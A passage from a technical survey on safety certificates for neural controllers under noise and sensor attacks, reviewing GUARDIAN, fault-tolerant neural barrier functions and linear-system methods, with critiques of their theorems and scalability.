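So and colleagues also show that preventing an exit requires the average inward push on h to grow without limit, and fast enough, near the edge of the safe set. A motor with a maximum torque cannot supply such a push. If the ratio of the push to the variance of the noise in h grows like γ/hᵖ, the state never reaches the edge when p > 1, or when p = 1 and γ ≥ ½. When p < 1 and the noise does not fade, the state reaches the edge with positive probability, even though the push still grows without limit.

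| Work | Where the noise enters | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Žikelić and colleagues | Plant | Until the goal |
| Su and colleagues | Plant, vanishing at the target | All time |
| *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* | Plant, vanishing at the target | All time |
| *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* | Plant | Finite time |
| *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* | Plant and, in one case, sensors | All time, partly refuted |

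### Small changes to every reading

Some attackers can change every reading, but only slightly. A certificate that tolerates the resulting state error already covers this attack. But if a neural network estimates the state from camera images, a tiny change in the pixels can cause a large error in the estimate.

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, calculate the possible state error while the system runs. Their safety filter needs a known limit on how far the attacker can change each reading, and works in three steps:

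- The true readings must lie in a box around the received ones. A neural network verifier bounds the estimator's output over this box. Adding a bound on the estimator's ordinary error gives a set of states that contains the true one.
- A calculation done in advance gives a value function J. It is non-negative exactly at the states from which some choice of controls keeps the system safe, whatever the disturbances in the plant.
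- The filter keeps the proposed control if J would be non-negative at the next step for every possible state and disturbance. Otherwise, it chooses the control that makes the lowest possible value of J as high as possible.

J serves the same purpose as a barrier function, but it is computed on a grid of states rather than trained. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

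Some of the possible states may be ones that no control can keep safe. The proof shows that the true state still remains safe if the control is a single number and all the possible states near the edge of the safe set require a push in the same direction. The filter then pushes in that direction as hard as the actuator allows. Since the true state was safe, some control would have kept it safe, and a stronger push in the safe direction is at least as good.

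Near an obstacle that a robot can pass on either side, the possible states may require the robot to move in opposite directions, and the proof no longer applies. The proof also requires the bound on the estimator's ordinary error to hold for every image. Rober and colleagues propose setting this bound in a calibration stage after training, but testing a finite set of images cannot prove that the bound holds for all the others.

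In their main test, a simulated aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centre line. A network estimates its position and heading from images of 8 × 16 pixels. An attack that changed each pixel value by at most 0.021 steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, but the aircraft stayed on the runway when the filter was used. For part of that run, some of the aircraft's possible states were off the runway, and the filter commanded the sharpest possible turn back. Each step took about 0.03 seconds to compute, within the control interval of 0.1 seconds.

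A second test shows why the error bound should depend on the state. A vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. The same attack caused larger estimation errors when most of the landmarks lay near a diagonal line than when the four formed a square. The filter detected the difference and kept the vehicle further from the boundary in the vulnerable areas. An ordinary filter, which assumed the estimate was correct, did not keep all the trajectories safe.

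The third test compared GUARDIAN with the tightened barrier conditions described earlier, on a system with one state variable. With sensor errors of 0.1, the adaptive filter of Daş and colleagues let the system cross the safety limit, while the fixed-margin and measurement-robust filters kept it safe but were more cautious than GUARDIAN. When the errors doubled, the measurement-robust condition sometimes had no solution. GUARDIAN kept the system safe at both levels.

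### The smallest error that causes a failure

For a network that chooses from a few fixed actions, a search can find the smallest attack that causes a failure from a given starting state. The search builds a tree of future states in which each branch is an action. At each state, a neural network verifier finds the smallest sensor error that would make the network choose each action, which is zero for the action it would normally choose.

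The search ranks paths by the largest error along each one and always extends the path where that error is smallest. The first path to reach an unsafe state therefore has the smallest maximum error of any path that does. An attack with smaller errors cannot cause a failure from the same starting state within the number of steps searched, up to the precision of the verifier's results.

For example, the robot from earlier steers left or right around a flat obstacle, moving 1 cm sideways at each update. At an offset y from the centre line, an error must be slightly larger than |y| to reverse its choice. If the robot starts 1 m away with an offset of 5 mm, an attacker can make it zigzag into the obstacle with errors just over 5 mm, but must reverse each of its first 51 choices. If it starts with an offset of 105 mm, the attacker needs an error of more than 105 mm to reverse even the first choice.

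The smallest harmful error varies with the starting state, so the search for it has to be repeated for each one. Sampling many starting states can suggest which is most vulnerable but does not prove it. A certificate may guarantee a lower error tolerance than the system actually has, but the guarantee covers every starting state in the certificate's region and has no time limit.

### Attacks on a few sensors

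An attacker who controls a sensor completely can make it report anything. No finite ε covers the resulting error, so the controller has to rely on redundant sensors.

In *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults and Attacks*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024) assume that the designer has a list of possible attack patterns, each a set of sensors that the attacker may control. The system has this list, but the pattern that has occurred is unknown.

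For each pattern, the system runs an extended Kalman filter that leaves out the sensors in that pattern. A Kalman filter is an observer that weights each correction by how noisy the plant and the sensors are, and the extended version handles nonlinear plants. Whichever pattern occurs, at least one filter uses only uncompromised sensors. The controller looks for the smallest control that satisfies a barrier condition for every filter's estimate at once. Each condition includes a margin γ for the filter's ordinary error.

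False measurements can push the estimates so far apart that no control satisfies every condition. The system then has to exclude some of the filters. To identify them, it runs a further filter for each pair of patterns, which ignores the sensors in both. If patterns 1 and 2 give conflicting estimates and one of them has occurred, the filter for that pair is accurate. The system discards whichever of the first two estimates is too far from that filter's estimate.

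The sensors that remain after removing any two patterns must therefore still be enough to estimate the state. For example, if an attacker may control any one of three position sensors, each pairwise filter still has one honest sensor. The number of filters grows quickly. If an attacker may control any two of ten sensors, the 45 patterns require 375 filters, 330 of them pairwise.

The barrier function is a neural network. Its training loss penalises the network for labelling unsafe states as safe. It also penalises estimates near the edge of the network's safe set when no single control satisfies all the conditions for them. Another term rewards a larger safe set.

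Zhang and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary neural barrier in two simulations:

- A mobile robot had to stay on a road and avoid a pedestrian. The attacker could falsify one of two satellite position readings. The robot hit the pedestrian with the ordinary barrier and avoided it with the fault-tolerant one.
- A spacecraft with six state variables had to keep its distance from another satellite between 0.25 and 1.5. The attack shifted one position reading by about −1. Only the fault-tolerant controller kept the distance within these limits.

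These tests do not show that the method needs its full set of filters. Each test had only two attack patterns, and the sensors outside both patterns were enough to estimate the state. A single Kalman filter using only those sensors would have been immune to either attack. The method becomes necessary when the attacker could control any sensor, as with the three position sensors above, because then no fixed group of sensors is always safe to trust.

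The training samples do not prove that a suitable control always exists either. The theorem requires the spacing between samples to shrink to zero, but for the spacecraft, each cell of the sampling grid was 1 unit wide, twice the diameter of the forbidden zone around the other satellite.

### The claim of safety for all time

Zhang and colleagues also state a theorem that the system stays safe for all time with probability at least 1 − δ under any pattern on the list, where the designer chooses δ. Their model includes Gaussian noise in both the plant and the sensors, and this noise never fades. The theorem fails for two reasons.

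It assumes that the honest filter's error stays below γ for all time with probability at least 1 − δ. In a linear system under this kind of noise, the error keeps fluctuating and eventually exceeds any fixed limit, so the probability that it stays below γ for all time is zero.

Even if the error stayed below γ, the barrier condition would not be enough. Like the refuted condition, it limits only the average rate at which the barrier function falls, and does not require the unlimited push near the edge that So and colleagues found necessary.

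If the safe set is bounded and the actuators have limits, noise has at least a fixed positive chance of driving the state out in any given second. By the exit argument, the probability of staying safe for all time is then zero, not the claimed 1 − δ. The claim might still hold for an unbounded safe set, for example if a robot passes a pedestrian once and keeps driving away. The method may also keep a system safe for a long time with high probability, but the theorem does not establish how this probability depends on the length of time.

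### When the sensors fit several states

*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) considers attacks that leave the true state uncertain. The attacker knows the whole system, chooses any s of the p sensors and can set their readings to any values, but the choice of sensors stays fixed. The plant is linear and discrete-time, and the theory assumes that the other sensors are exact.

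The measurements always identify the true state if and only if the system remains observable after any 2s sensors are removed. Two different states can both fit the data if each requires a different group of s sensors to be corrupted. Only the sensors outside both groups can then be used to distinguish the two states, and there may be as few as p − 2s of them.

When this condition fails, the filter takes each group of p − s sensors, treats their readings as uncorrupted, and finds the states that fit them. The true state is always among these states. If the system stays observable after any s sensors are removed, only finitely many states fit the data.

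Safety then requires one control that satisfies the barrier condition at all of these states. For a single linear barrier function h, the condition is

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), with 0 < γ < 1,

so each possible state adds one linear constraint to a quadratic program. Suppose two sensors disagree about a vehicle's distance from a wall, one giving 2 m and the other 5 m. The filter does not need to find out which is right, because it can choose a control that is safe at both distances.

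If infinitely many states fit the data, such as all the points on a line, the barrier constraint must also be the same for every state on the line. Otherwise, some point far along the line would violate the constraint.

A similar condition determines which safe sets a designer can guarantee before seeing any data. Tan and colleagues illustrate it with a vehicle moving in a plane, with two sensors for each position coordinate and two for each velocity coordinate. An attacker who controls one position sensor can add a constant offset to its reading. The two sensors for that coordinate then give different readings, but both fit the same motion, so the data cannot show which is right. The attacker cannot create the same doubt about velocity, because changes in position also show how fast the vehicle is moving. The designer can therefore guarantee limits on speed in advance, but not limits on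 position.

Once the vehicle has collected some data, the filter can enforce position limits too. In a simulation with three of the eight sensors under attack, four states fitted the data. The filter kept both the true trajectory and the attacker's invented one within the limits. The simulation added small Gaussian noise to every sensor, and the filter used an empirical threshold to decide which readings agreed. The theorem covers neither the noise nor the threshold, and it assumes that the quadratic program always has a solution.

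This method, which does not use a neural certificate, makes weaker assumptions about redundancy than the fault-tolerant neural barrier. However, it works only for linear plants, while the neural barrier is designed for nonlinear ones.

### Power grids and industrial plants

Tan and colleagues mention power grids and water distribution as systems open to attack, and cite Stuxnet, malware that targeted an industrial control system, but their own test uses a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues tested a robot and a spacecraft, and Rober and colleagues tested an aircraft, a vehicle and a system with one state variable. None of these tests provides direct evidence about certified neural controllers in power grids or industrial plants under false measurements. Xie and colleagues simulated a chemical reactor, which is closer to an industrial setting, but their theorem covers bounded sensor noise, not arbitrary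 false readings.

Both methods would be hard to use in a large plant with many sensors. If an attacker could control any three of 100 sensors, the fault-tolerant neural barrier would need more than a billion Kalman filters. The method of Tan and colleagues would have to consider 161,700 groups of sensors at each step, and they note that it may not scale to large systems. Considering fewer attack patterns would reduce both numbers, but the guarantee would then depend on the attacker using only those patterns.
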